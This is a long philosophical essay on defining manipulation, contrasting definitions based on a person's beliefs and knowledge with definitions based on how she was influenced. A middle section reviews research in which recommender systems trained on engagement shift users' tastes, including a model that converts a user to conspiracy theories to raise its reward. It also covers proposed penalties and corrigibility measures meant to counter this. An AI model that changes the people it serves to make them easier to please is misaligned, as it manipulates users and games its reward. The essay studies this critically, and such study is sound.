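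David Lewis argued in *Desire as Belief* (1988) that this view conflicts with decision theory. *Desire Beyond Belief* summarises the version he attacked as the claim that the strength of a rational person's desire for something always equals her degree of belief in a related proposition, which we can read as "this would be good".

Let A be the proposition that Janice stays at home, and G the proposition that staying at home would be good. If Lewis's opponents are right, how strongly she desires A always equals the probability she gives G. Lewis also assumed that learning A does not change how desirable A is. This assumption, called invariance, seems reasonable because we judge how desirable A is by considering only the possibilities in which A is true, and learning A does not change their relative probabilities. Together, the two claims imply that learning A can never change the probability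 Janice gives G.

But it can. Suppose she starts out thinking that all four combinations of A and G, true or false, are equally likely. She then learns that at least one of the two propositions is true, which leaves three combinations:

- A and G are both true.
- A is true and G is false.
- A is false and G is true.

G is true in two of the three combinations, so her probability for G is 2/3, and her desire to stay at home is also 2/3. If she now learns that she will stay, only the first two combinations remain, and her probability for G falls to 1/2. Her desire to stay should therefore fall to 1/2, but under invariance it cannot change. Similar conflicts arise in all but trivial cases, so Lewis concluded that desire is not belief.

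The best-known reply is that Lewis's opponents should have talked about expected goodness. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argues that a rational person desires a thing to the degree that she expects it to be good, and that this is consistent with decision theory. In the example, if staying at home has a value of 1 when it is good and 0 when it is not, its expected goodness is the probability that it is good, given that she stays. That probability is 1/2 both before and after she learns that she will stay, so there is no contradiction.

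Others reject Lewis's assumptions. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, argue that invariance is inconsistent with the standard version of the decision theory he used. Roughly, if desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be, it must change once the person has the news. However, even without using invariance, they refute some versions of the claim that desire is belief. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that Lewis's own principles show one of his essential assumptions to be false. *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* considers another way out, which is to accept the argument but restrict it to extremely idealised reasoners.

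If Lewis is right, Mike can change Janice's preferences without changing any belief about what is good, and a knowledge-state definition will miss it.

If Broome is right, that does little to help these definitions. He thinks both sides of the dispute should accept his claim about expected goodness. Someone who thinks a thing is good for Janice only because she values it can accept the claim, so it does not show that her preferences are beliefs.

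Even if Janice's preferences were beliefs about what is good, applying a test for false beliefs would require knowing whether those beliefs were true. There may be no fact about whether a week at home is better than a probably enjoyable trip, in which case Mike has not given her a false belief. Or what is good for Janice may depend on her own tastes, in which case her new belief is true because Mike has changed those tastes.

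The test could detect his influence only if some tastes were mistaken regardless of what the person thought of them. But then it would also classify a friend who sincerely argued Janice into a mistaken taste as manipulative, and it would miss a father who conditioned her into a correct one.

### How a system can gain by changing its users' tastes

Mike would need years to change Janice's tastes, but a recommender system interacts with its users every day. Like the video service's system in the first section, it can score better in training by changing their tastes.

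Developers often train such systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to increase their total. A recommender might receive one point per click, whether the click reflects the user's original tastes or a taste the system gave her.

In the 2022 simulation described earlier, Carroll and colleagues represented tastes as directions on a circle. All users started with similar tastes. Their choices would be more predictable if their tastes moved elsewhere on the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there. The researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement over the whole interaction and another to maximise it one step at a time. They scored the content users chose both by their tastes at the time and by the tastes they started with.

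| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Whole interaction | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Whole interaction, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The second recommender performed best when judged by users' current tastes and worst when judged by their original ones. To train the third, the researchers added two terms to the reward. One measured how much users would have valued the content with their original tastes, and the other with the tastes they would have developed if they had been shown random content. This reduced engagement but kept users' tastes much closer to their original ones.

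The results show that the incentive can work as the theory predicts, and that a penalty can counteract it. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation to reward changing users' tastes, so the results do not show how strong the incentive is in real products.

### Eight objectives for a system that can change its users

Using the user's original tastes as the standard has a drawback, because people often change for good reasons. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, therefore compare several standards in a single formal model. It has five parts:

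- a set S of states of the world
- a set Θ of states of the person's mind
- a set A of actions the system can take
- a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of each new world state s′ and mental state θ′ after action a
- a reward function R_θ for each mental state θ, which measures how the person would evaluate what happens if she were in that state

The usual model of reinforcement learning has only one reward function. When a system's actions can change a person's reward function, we have to decide which version to use to evaluate those actions.

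In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later exposure at +100. After three exposures the total is +100, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as they happen will convert him. In a second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but if a system motivates him to become one, he will hate being a poet.

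The table gives the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare and the main problem with each.

| Objective | How it evaluates the system's behaviour | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's evaluation at each moment | It rewards making her easier to please, as with Bob |
| Final reward | By her evaluation at the end | It ignores any earlier objections to the influence |
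| Initial reward | By her evaluation at the start | It can lock in her first preferences, or make Derek miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | By the evaluations she would have had without the system | It can still favour making Derek a poet, and gives up on helping her improve her preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | In real time, but allowing only behaviour that leaves her evaluations to develop as they would have without the system | It may allow little except inaction |
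| Myopic reward | By her evaluation of the next step only | It can still reward clickbait, which pays immediately |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose them, and pursuing them can still change her |
| Pareto-unambiguous desirability | By requiring that every version of her that the system could bring about likes the result at least as much as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

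When several policies meet the last requirement, the system must choose one of them, but it can't choose a policy if another qualifying policy would be better for some version of the person and worse for none. This rule doesn't help with Bob. His current self prefers inaction to any exposure, so the system must do nothing.

Making a system plan less far ahead would rule out some slow forms of influence, but not clickbait. A system that plans further ahead can take into account that clickbait eventually loses the user's trust, but it can also benefit from slower forms of influence. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this second effect for a simple class of models in which the person can change only once. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without it, real-time reward will favour the change whenever the system plans far enough ahead.

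They also point out that retelling Bob's story can make the influence seem desirable, even though the mathematics stays the same. Suppose the system gets Bob to exercise. He hates the idea and evaluates the first session at −100, but afterwards he loves exercise and evaluates each further session at +100. Many people would be glad the system had changed him. Yet his preferences change in the same way in both stories, so a definition that considered only his preferences before and after would have to classify the two cases alike.

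The model also does not separate preferences from beliefs. A mental state θ includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, so telling her that a restaurant has closed could count as changing her reward function. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be strange to call this a change in what she wants, but they think beliefs and preferences are hard to separate in practice. Existing methods infer people's preferences from their choices and feedback, and Janice's decision to stay at home could reflect either her beliefs or her preferences. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) add in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that an AI system may not represent beliefs and preferences separately.

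In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) do separate a person's beliefs from her preferences, using one variable for each. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. They reject Pareto-unambiguous desirability as too conservative and instead propose limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs and how much conflict it may create between the layers. This would allow some influence on Bob, but someone would still have to set the limits. Their paper is a theoretical sketch, and they have not tested it on people.

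Personalised language models make the question more pressing. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that models should adapt to each user instead of to an average of many people. She acknowledges that this could lock in users' values or manipulate them, but thinks developers can manage the risk by limiting personalisation. Few studies seem to have measured how much such systems change what people want, as opposed to what they click on.

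### Comparing with what the person would otherwise have wanted

Some of these proposals compare the person with how she would have been without the system. The AI safety researcher Max Harms uses a similar comparison to define an AI system that empowers people and lets them correct it. Let π be the system's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and π₀ the null policy, under which it does nothing. Harms scores a policy as follows:

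score(π) = empowerment(π) × sim( P(V | π), P(V | π₀) )

Empowerment measures how much the policy increases the person's ability to shape the world through her own actions, compared with the null policy. P(V | π) gives the probability of each set of values she might end up with under the policy. The function sim measures how similar two such distributions are, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

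For example, suppose that if the system does nothing, there is an 80% chance that Janice will end up valuing adventure more than comfort and a 20% chance of the reverse. If it talks to her, each outcome has a 50% chance. One simple way to measure similarity is to take the smaller of the two probabilities for each outcome and add them up, which gives 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The conversation therefore lowers the system's score by 30%, regardless of how it changed her mind.

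Harms warns that his formalism has critical flaws. He acknowledges that the comparison would discourage a system even from discussing the history of philosophy with someone, because the discussion might change her values in ways she would welcome.

The comparison can also stop a system from protecting people. Suppose Mike will condition Janice to prefer comfort unless the system intervenes. Her values under the null policy are then the ones Mike gives her, so a system that protects her gets a lower score. The system might even get a higher score by manipulating her on Mike's behalf. Harms suggests comparing her values only over a short period, as if the system had frozen for a minute. Her values would barely change in that minute, so the system could defend her without a large penalty. But a recommender that shifted her tastes very slightly every minute might also avoid a large penalty, because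 each comparison would start from the tastes it had already changed.

Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, objects that even true information can change what a person wants. If he is right, the comparison penalises a system for informing people. Harms replies that he means only terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake, and not her plans for achieving them. If a system tells someone that a shop has closed, she no longer wants to go there, but her terminal values are the same, so the comparison does not penalise the system. Byrnes has since conceded that he may have overstated his objection.

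Harms's reply works well for the closed shop. In terms of expected utility, the information changes the probability that she will find what she needs there, but not how much she values finding it. The reply works less well when facts change what someone cares about. Suppose a man watches an accurate film about a slaughterhouse and stops eating meat. If he already cared about animals and had not known how they were treated, the film changed only his beliefs and plans. But if he had not cared about animals before and now does, the film changed his terminal values. He may not know which happened, and a system would have to work it out before calculating the penalty.

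Harms worries that an AI system could distort his values by telling him a series of facts, so he does not want to exempt all true information. But his measure would give the same penalty to a film that made the man care about animals and one that made him stop caring, if each changed his values by the same amount. This is true even if the man would endorse only one of the changes on reflection.

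## Interfering with how a person reasons

The seller who scents her house with pine changes how a buyer reasons from what he sees to what he thinks the house is worth. Changing his tastes would instead change what he wants from the decision.

Cohen draws a general distinction from cases like this. Judging well requires accurate information, which Cohen calls the content of judgement, and good reasoning about that information, which Cohen calls its form. A deceiver supplies false content, and the victim reasons normally from it to a false belief. A misleading manipulator instead disturbs the form, for example by fixing the victim's attention on some considerations and deflecting it from others. Cohen therefore prefers to define manipulation as intentionally influencing someone in a predictable direction by means that compromise good judgement.

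### Pills, scents and suitcases

In another of Cohen's examples, a drug company makes its tranquillisers blue because it knows that people associate tranquillity more with blue than with orange. A rival sells the same drug in orange pills. The public buys more of the blue pills, wrongly believing they are stronger.

Cohen argues that the company has manipulated its customers without deceiving them. A pill must have some colour, and no colour is truthful or untruthful. He contrasts this with Kant's example of a man who packs his suitcase in plain view so that others will think he is leaving on a journey. The man says nothing, but people commonly take packing to mean that someone is about to travel, so he has in effect told them something false. The smell of pine conveys nothing to a buyer about a house's value. We could state what she smells as "this house smells of pine", but that is true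 and is not her false belief.

One might object that the company conceals why it chose blue. Cohen replies that a speaker's state of mind matters to his truthfulness when he is vouching for something, and the company isn't vouching for anything by choosing a colour. It would also be hard to know where disclosure should stop, because the pill's size, the brand name, the box design and the leaflet's wording influence buyers too.

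This argument works only if the colour has no conventional meaning. Where there is a convention, using a colour can be untruthful. A plumber who puts the red marker on the cold tap misinforms people just as he would by writing "hot" on it. If drug companies reserved blue for their strongest sedatives, a company that coloured a weak pill blue would be making a false claim. Some packaging will fall between a loose association and a convention, and Cohen's distinction will be hard to apply to it.

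The pill, the scent and the packed suitcase all leave people with false beliefs, so we cannot use the presence of a false belief to distinguish deception from mere manipulation in Cohen's sense. We also cannot use it to establish that either has occurred. Suppose a third company makes the same drug in blue because its founder likes the colour. Its customers make the same mistake, but nobody has manipulated them.

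### Misleading people with true statements

Cohen extends his distinction to true statements that mislead. Suppose two neighbouring shops both charge £100 for a kettle in cash and £103 by card. One shopkeeper puts up a sign about a surcharge for cards. The other advertises a discount for cash, expecting most people to conclude wrongly that his shop is cheaper. Cohen says we can't accuse the second shopkeeper of convincing anyone of a falsehood unless we also accuse the first, because they have provided the same information. If 95% of customers pay by card, "discount" is the more natural description.

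In his other examples, a doctor gives a patient so much accurate detail that she misunderstands her situation, and an advertiser sets accurate information to a cheerful tune. The tune makes listeners feel good about the product, and they then form unfounded beliefs about it.

Cohen also thinks that someone can state a falsehood and get another person to believe it without deceiving him. Suppose a man tells his business partner something false that sounds too implausible to believe. As the man planned, the partner reasons that it would be reckless to say such a thing if it weren't true, and that the man is not reckless, so he believes it. For Cohen, deception requires the falsehood to directly cause the false belief, meaning that the listener takes the falsehood to justify the belief. The partner relies on his estimate of the man's character, so Cohen classifies the case as manipulation.

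This seems to be the weakest of his classifications. The partner may have reasoned well from what he knew about the man, in which case the man used the partner's judgement without impairing it. Krstić and Saville argue in *Deception (Under Uncertainty) as a Kind of Manipulation* (2019) that deceiving someone who is uncertain need not add a false premise to her reasoning, and that some manipulation uses the victim's reasoning instead of interfering with it. If they are right, the difference between form and content does not match the difference between manipulation and deception.

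### Whether these cases are deception after all

In *Deceiving versus manipulating*, Don Fallis agrees with Cohen that people can manipulate others into false beliefs without deceiving them, and thinks this is even more common than Cohen suggests, especially online. But he argues that Cohen's definition excludes some clear cases of deception, and he defends a definition based on evidence instead.

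Fallis also disagrees with Cohen about whether deception is worse than manipulation. Cohen holds that people have a strict duty not to communicate falsehoods, but at most a weaker duty to make sure that others reason well about what they hear. He adds that ordinary life would be impossible without some manipulation, such as smiling to ease a conversation or waiting for a good moment to ask a favour. Fallis replies that if manipulation is less serious than deception, then much of what happens on the internet is a moral improvement on old-fashioned deception, which is hard to accept.

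In 2024, Vladimir Krstić rejected the argument that some manipulation intended to cause false beliefs is not deceptive. In the argument's strongest version, behaviour is manipulative but not deceptive if it compromises the victim's reasoning, and deceptive but not manipulative if it exposes her to misleading evidence that then justifies her false belief. Philosophers have used this argument against the traditional analysis of deception, which says that intentionally causing someone to acquire a false belief is enough. Krstić considers the traditional analysis consistent with our most basic intuitions.

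The argument has trouble with mixed cases. Suppose a seller shows a buyer a forged valuation and then hurries her so that she won't examine it properly. He has given her misleading evidence and compromised her reasoning. The argument therefore implies that he deceived her without manipulating her and also manipulated her without deceiving her.

A defender could concede that one act can be both and still say that the pine scent, on its own, deceives nobody. Krstić's case is weaker against this more modest claim because, as Cohen points out, the traditional analysis implies that someone who intentionally gives a person a false belief by stimulating her brain has deceived her. Few people would say that he had. If we exclude brain stimulation because it does not engage her judgement, we can reasonably ask whether a scent engages it in the right way.

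Krstić's own account, in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025), does not require an intention. It proposes that a thing is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead. A company might try ten colours of pill and keep the one that sells best, without asking why. If blue sells best because it makes people overestimate the drug, misleading them is arguably the colour's function, and the company deceives its customers without meaning to.

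Whoever is right, a test for false beliefs can detect the scent's influence. The test works less well when people reason badly but end up believing the truth.

### True beliefs reached by a bad route

The blue pill might be an example. How calm someone feels depends partly on what she expects, so a blue tranquilliser may work better for a person who expects it to. Her belief that it works better for her would then be true, even though she holds it only because of the colour.

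Suppose a doctor correctly diagnoses diabetes in a patient who feels well and doesn't believe him. Instead of going through her blood results with her, he talks about blindness and amputation until she is too frightened to go on doubting him. Everything he says is true, and so is the belief she ends up with. Checking only for accuracy would reveal nothing wrong, although he overcame her doubts without answering them.

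Whether she *knows* that she has diabetes is a different question. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates describes a skilled speaker who persuades jurors to give the correct verdict on a crime that only an eyewitness could know about. He says that the jurors' judgement is true but is not knowledge. Many modern theories of knowledge also require that a person reach the belief in a sound way. Depending on the theory, she must have good evidence, have used a reliable method, or hold a belief that she would not easily have held if it were false.

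If the doctor could just as easily have frightened this patient into accepting a wrong diagnosis, the patient is right partly by luck, and on many of these theories she does not know that she has diabetes. So a test that requires every new belief to be knowledge could detect influence that a test requiring only true beliefs would miss.

Whether she knows the diagnosis depends on the details, though. If fear made her look properly at the blood results and she now believes the diagnosis because of them, she does know it. If she ignored the results, a theory that requires a reliable method could count her belief as knowledge or not, depending on how we describe her method. She was believing a competent doctor, which is a reliable method, but she was also believing whatever was most frightening, which is not.

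Some bad routes to a true belief also leave a person with false beliefs about other things. Suppose Irving wants Tonya to choose a fixed-rate mortgage, which is the right choice for her. She is good with figures, so he spends weeks finding fault with her calculations until she stops trusting herself and takes his word for it. Her belief about the mortgage is true, but she may now falsely believe that she is bad with figures. If she is only unsure, she may no longer know that she is good with them, and the test for lost knowledge could detect that.

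In an example from Moti Gorin, a woman called Mildred has dementia and an infection but refuses to go to hospital. Her son waits until she mistakes him for his dead father, then plays along and tells her to go, and she agrees. She may now correctly believe that she should go to hospital, but she also believes that her husband is alive and has just told her to go.

Checking all of a person's beliefs therefore detects more bad routes than checking only her final conclusion, but it would also count against people who are trying to convey the truth. Cohen describes an official who took the minutes of the British War Cabinet during the Second World War. The discussions were often incoherent, and one general would say "China" when he meant Russia, so the official wrote down what he judged people had meant. Readers who mistook the minutes for a transcript would have false beliefs about the words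 but a more accurate idea of the discussion than a real transcript would have given them. Cohen does not count such editing as deception if the readers care about the discussion as a whole rather than the exact words.

Requiring knowledge creates another problem, because the framework of runs and points can't provide the notion of knowledge that the test needs. In that framework, the patient knows that she has diabetes only if she has it at every point compatible with her local state. Blood tests are occasionally wrong, so there may be a point at which she has seen the same results but does not have diabetes. She would then not know that she has diabetes, even if the doctor had explained the results. To distinguish explaining from frightening, the test has to use a more ordinary notion of knowledge, which allows for a small risk of error.

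The ordinary notion of knowledge already includes facts about how a person came to believe something. A test that uses this notion still fits the wording of a knowledge-state definition, since it mentions only what she knows and believes. But it detects the doctor's influence because "knows" imposes a condition on how she formed her belief, so it is partly a process-based test. It is also too strict to define manipulation. If a woman asks a passer-by the time and he reads it from a stopped clock that happens to be right, she gets a true belief that is not knowledge, but he has not manipulated her.

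### Manipulating people with good arguments

Perhaps a definition of manipulation should depend on whether the influence bypassed or damaged the person's reasoning. Gorin (2014) writes in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that if there is a dominant view of manipulation, it is that manipulation occurs only when someone intentionally bypasses or subverts another person's rational capacities. These include the abilities to revise beliefs logically, to weigh options by one's own values and to act on the result.

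This view needs an account of how much bypassing is too much. Cohen doubts that purely rational persuasion exists outside fields such as logic and mathematics, because emotions and circumstances always influence what strikes people as a good reason. If he is right, almost every influence bypasses reason to some degree.

Gorin instead objects that a manipulator may not need to bypass reason at all. In one case from *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, a medical researcher is struggling to recruit terminally ill patients for a drug trial. He truthfully tells them that the new drug often has serious side effects, but that in an earlier study it extended life twice as long as their current drug does. He leaves out that this means two months instead of one. Many people would prefer one comfortable month to two uncomfortable ones. The researcher manipulates the patients, but he needs them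 to understand what he says and weigh it against their own goals, so he has not bypassed their reasoning.

Defenders of the dominant view could say that he subverted reason. But this could mean several things, and Gorin finds a problem with each.

Interfering with how a person reasons might mean actively disrupting their thinking, as politicians do when they frighten the public before proposing a security law. But a doctor who wants a patient to agree to an operation can mention the 90% who survive instead of the 10% who die. She exploits an existing flaw in the patient's rational capacities without changing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many nudges similarly exploit mental shortcuts and biases that work outside people's awareness.

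Subverting a person's reason might instead mean preventing it from serving their own ends, which would cover exploiting its flaws. But the doctor could use the same wording to help a panicking patient make the choice he would have made if calm. Gorin still counts this as manipulation, even though it would serve the patient's ends.

In Gorin's most difficult case, a man named Jacques reasons without bias or panic. After long reflection, he has concluded that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. He believes in God, so he wants to live. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to him, hoping that Jacques will kill himself. Jacques thinks the arguments through, accepts them and kills himself.

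One could reply that reason is supposed to guide people towards what they really have reason to do, and that Jacques had no good reason to die. The philosopher Claudia Mills similarly argues that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. But James never told Jacques that God's absence was a reason for suicide, because Jacques already thought so. Mills's account also doesn't cover some manipulators who offer no reasons, such as someone who smokes in front of a recovering smoker and leaves cigarettes where she will find them. And if, as Mills says, manipulators care only about whether a reason works, they should be happy to use a good one when it works better.

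Gorin argues that a manipulator can use good reasons. He imagines a man who plans to tell a woman an outrageous lie in two months, and who spends those months trying to win her trust with sensible advice, sound arguments and easily verified facts. If she later read about the plan in his diary, she could reasonably say that he had been manipulating her all along, even when his arguments were good. Gorin claims that the attitudes she acquired in those months are the ones she would have had if she were ideally informed and rational.

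This is true of what she learned from the advice, but not of her trust in him. If she had been ideally informed, she would have known he was planning to lie and would not have trusted him. Her belief that he is honest is false, so a test for false beliefs could detect what he did.

The same answer doesn't work for Jacques. Suppose God does not exist and James's arguments are sound. Jacques then has no new false beliefs and has lost no knowledge. His new belief is knowledge, since he reached it by careful reasoning from good arguments. He might even have known about the inheritance. His view that life without God is not worth living may be mistaken, but he held it before James said anything.

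A defender of the dominant view could accept all this and deny that James manipulated Jacques, because the working definition of manipulation excludes rational persuasion and James persuaded him rationally. On this view, James did something terrible through honest argument, much as someone might by giving a murderer accurate directions. This answer is coherent, and Gorin's case against it rests largely on the intuition that James's conduct was manipulative. The recruitment case is more secure, because few people would deny that the researcher manipulated his patients. It shows that manipulation need not bypass reason, but a defender can still say that hiding the number of months subverted the patients' reasoning.

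If James did manipulate Jacques, neither Jacques's beliefs nor the quality of his reasoning can explain why. A philosophy lecturer who knew nothing about Jacques's views on suicide might have given him the same arguments in good faith. Jacques would have reasoned the same way and reached the same conclusion, but nobody would say she had manipulated him. The lecturer would have chosen the arguments because she thought they were good, whereas James chose them for what they would make Jacques do. Gorin bases his own account on this kind of difference, proposing that manipulation is influence that fails to track reasons.

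## What knowledge states leave out, and attempts to put it in

James and the philosophy lecturer give Jacques the same arguments and leave him with the same beliefs, but at most one of them manipulates him. The two landlords and the two Hansels form similar pairs, and all three pairs illustrate the same argument against knowledge-state definitions. The version below is a reconstruction, because the philosophers who write about manipulation argue from cases and don't use information sets.

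### The argument from identical knowledge states

A patient is deciding whether to have an operation, and her surgeon tells her that 90% of patients survive it. In one run, he chooses those words because his patients find them clearer than the death rate. In another run, he earns a fee for each operation, and he chooses them because more patients agree when they hear the survival rate. His words and tone are the same in both runs. In both, the patient has no opinion about why he put it that way, and she agrees to the operation.

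Call the runs r₁ and r₂. Let m be a time before the surgeon speaks and m′ a time after she agrees. She cannot tell the runs apart at either time, so her information sets match:

K(r₁, m) = K(r₂, m) and K(r₁, m′) = K(r₂, m′)

The argument has three premises:

1. The patient knows and believes the same things in both runs, before and after the surgeon speaks, and the same beliefs are true.
2. A knowledge-state definition gives the same verdict on any two influences that match in this way.
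3. The surgeon manipulates her in the second run but not in the first.

Every possible knowledge-state definition must therefore count both runs as manipulation or neither, so it gets at least one of them wrong. Such pairs are easy to construct, because two runs give a person the same information sets whenever they differ only in something she cannot observe.

### Ways to resist the argument

The second premise is true by definition, so a defender of knowledge-state definitions has to reject one of the others.

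He could object to the first premise by pointing out that patients usually trust their surgeons. If a patient believes that her surgeon chose his words only to inform her, her belief is true in the first run and false in the second, and a definition could use this difference. But the argument requires only one patient who has no opinion about why the surgeon chose his words, and the wording can still affect her by making her picture survival. Misplaced trust is also a poor sign of manipulation. Suppose a third surgeon reads his words from a card that the hospital gives to everyone. A patient who thinks he chose them to inform her is wrong, but he has not manipulated her.

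The third premise is more open to dispute. One objection is that neither surgeon manipulates anyone, because a surgeon has to use some wording, and either wording will push patients one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man riding a packed subway car to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to shove a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, being unable to avoid some influence does not excuse using it on purpose.

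Or the defender could say that both surgeons manipulate her, since the wording has the same effect on her each time. The first surgeon would then be a manipulator without knowing it, as would anyone whose honest choice of words happened to sway a listener.

A better objection is that acting manipulatively is different from being manipulated, a distinction Klenk (2021) is sympathetic to in *(Online) manipulation*. The surgeons act differently, but the patient is in the same position in both cases, so a knowledge-state definition might still capture when a person has been manipulated. But we would then have to say either that the first surgeon's patient was manipulated although nobody acted manipulatively, or that the second surgeon's patient was not manipulated although the surgeon set out to manipulate her and succeeded.

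Noggle accepts something close to the third premise. He thinks the same activity can count as reminding someone of important facts or as misdirecting her, depending on where the speaker means to lead her.

Someone who is unconvinced by the surgeons must still answer the other pairs, since one good pair is enough to show that a person's reasons for exerting an influence can determine whether it is manipulation. To reject them all, he would have to hold that those reasons never do. That position is consistent, and it would suit anyone who wanted a definition they could apply without knowing those reasons. But it means that the Hansel who sulks to get his way and the Hansel who can't hide his disappointment either both manipulate Gretel or both don't.

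One can instead accept the argument and add more to the description of the person. We can then test the fuller description in the same way, by asking whether two episodes can match in everything it includes when only one of them is manipulation.

### Adding the person's history

The simplest addition is a memory of everything the person has been through, which computer scientists call perfect recall. Halpern and O'Neill define it using the list of local states that a person has gone through so far in a run, leaving out consecutive repetitions. If she was in state s, then s again, then s′, then s, her list is s, s′, s. She has perfect recall if, at every point she considers possible, her list is the same as her actual one. Her current state therefore always determines which states she has been in and in what order.

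This distinguishes Mike's weekend of badgering from his single remark at breakfast, and a patient who heard "90% survive" from one who heard "10% die".

The definition is less helpful with nagging because it leaves out repetitions. Suppose a mother's local state contains only the last thing her son said. If he asks for a phone ten times in a row, her state doesn't change after the first request, so her list of states is the same as if he had asked once. She can therefore have perfect recall in the technical sense without knowing how often he asked. For her to know this, her state would also have to record when he last asked, so that each new request changed it.

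Perfect recall, where the patient remembers everything that happened to her, does not separate the two surgeons, because the difference between them is never visible to her. She hears the same words at the same times in both runs, so she goes through the same sequence of states.

Even where it does help, it changes what kind of definition we have. Suppose a definition counts Mike's weekend as manipulation because Janice's final state records forty reproaches, and the breakfast as innocent because it records one. The verdict depends on how Mike influenced her, and her memory is only evidence of that. If Janice cancelled the trip on Sunday night, then banged her head and forgot the weekend, a definition that relied on her memory would clear Mike, even though he had done the same things and they had had the same effect on her choice.

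We could avoid this by keeping the record outside Janice's mind. A test that uses a record of what the influencer said, how often and in what tone may be a good one, but it is a process-based criterion, so it no longer judges the influence by the knowledge that results.

### Adding attention, emotion and desire

A more ambitious repair is to describe the person's attention, emotions and desires as well as her beliefs, and to set a norm for each. Philosophers call this the trickery account, because it treats deception as one of several ways to trick someone into a faulty state of mind. The table lists the norms in Noggle's 1996 version, with his examples.

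| Part of the state | Norm | Example of an attempt to breach it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Beliefs should be true | A swindler poses as a police officer and asks someone to withdraw her savings |
| Attention | People should attend to all and only the true beliefs that are relevant | Iago draws Othello's attention to red herrings |
| Desire | Desires should fit the person's beliefs about what she has most reason to do | Students condition a lecturer to speak from the hallway by paying attention only when he steps towards the door |
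| Emotion | Emotions should suit the situation | Mary has to cancel a picnic, and Paul tries to make Peter angry with her when sadness would be appropriate |
| Emotion and attention together | Emotions should make the most relevant things stand out | Jack reminds Jill that her employer may lay people off, so that she will be too anxious to argue about whose family to visit |

A definition can then count an influence as manipulation if the person is further from these norms after it than before. This covers many cases that the tests for false belief and lost knowledge missed. Janice feels too much guilt about her holiday, and the sister gives the commute too much thought.

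The norms also explain differences that have nothing to do with knowledge. In two cases from Barnhill, a woman bakes cookies before showing buyers round her house, and a bakery puts fresh cookies in an open window. Both use the smell to sell something. Barnhill counts only the first as manipulation, because the smell of cookies is an acceptable reason to buy cookies but not a house.

### Who sets the norms

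The patient's attention and emotions are the same with either surgeon, so adding them to the knowledge state still does not distinguish the two surgeons. Adding norms may distinguish them, depending on whose norms they are.

If the ideals are objective, thinking about the 90% who survive and not the 10% who die takes the patient equally far from them in both runs. If the ideals are the patient's own, the result is the same, because she has the same ideals in both runs. The surgeons differ only if we use the influencer's ideals. Suppose the first surgeon thinks the patient ought to have the survival rate in mind, and the second thinks she ought to weigh both figures and hopes that she won't. Only the second is trying to lead her away from what he considers ideal. This difference is in what the surgeons think and hope, so no description of the patient includes it.

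Noggle prefers the influencer's norms for two reasons. First, a person lies if he asserts what he does not believe, even if it happens to be true, and Noggle thinks manipulation should likewise be judged by the manipulator's own standards. Second, a rule against manipulation makes sense only if people can tell when they are breaking it, and an influencer knows his own standards better than anyone else's.

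The first reason is persuasive for deception, which depends on what the deceiver believes. It is less clear why the same should be true of emotions, and the cases in which a racist or an egoist has terrible ideals for other people count against that idea. Werner also discusses Barnhill's character Maria, an extreme narcissist who has no opinion about what is ideal for anyone else, and so has no ideals for other people that she could lead them away from.

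Barnhill is less settled than Noggle on whose ideals count. In her workshop draft, she measures people against the manipulator's ideals, but the definition she published in 2014 refers only to "ideals", without saying whose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent on the question.

Using the influencer's norms also makes the definition hard to apply. As Noggle acknowledges, if Smith makes Jones angry, we have to find out how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and how he expects his behaviour to change Jones's anger. Knowledge-state definitions were attractive partly because they avoided such questions.

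Barnhill also adds conditions that take the definition even further from the person's state. She imagines a father who secretly gives his daughter ecstasy to make her agreeable, and judges that drugging someone is not manipulation. She therefore requires that manipulation influence beliefs, desires or emotions "directly", though she concedes that this is imprecise. If charm and a drug could produce the same agreeable mood, this condition would distinguish them by how they produced it.

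She also excludes lying and overpowering someone's will, as when a stranger at a clearance sale glares at a shopper until she lets go of a coat. She requires, too, that the person fall short of the ideals in a way that typically goes against their own interests, or probably does in the circumstances. This requirement is meant to exempt a political adviser who tells a president that tough-looking decisions will get him re-elected. The president may act far too selfishly as a result, but in her view the adviser has only given him information and advice. She admits that readers may find the exclusions for lying and intimidation ad hoc.

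### Pressure and weakness of will

Pressure is the hardest case for the trickery account. In another of Barnhill's examples, a couple are discussing a camping trip that only one of them wants. That parent calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?" They cheer, and the other parent agrees so as not to disappoint them.

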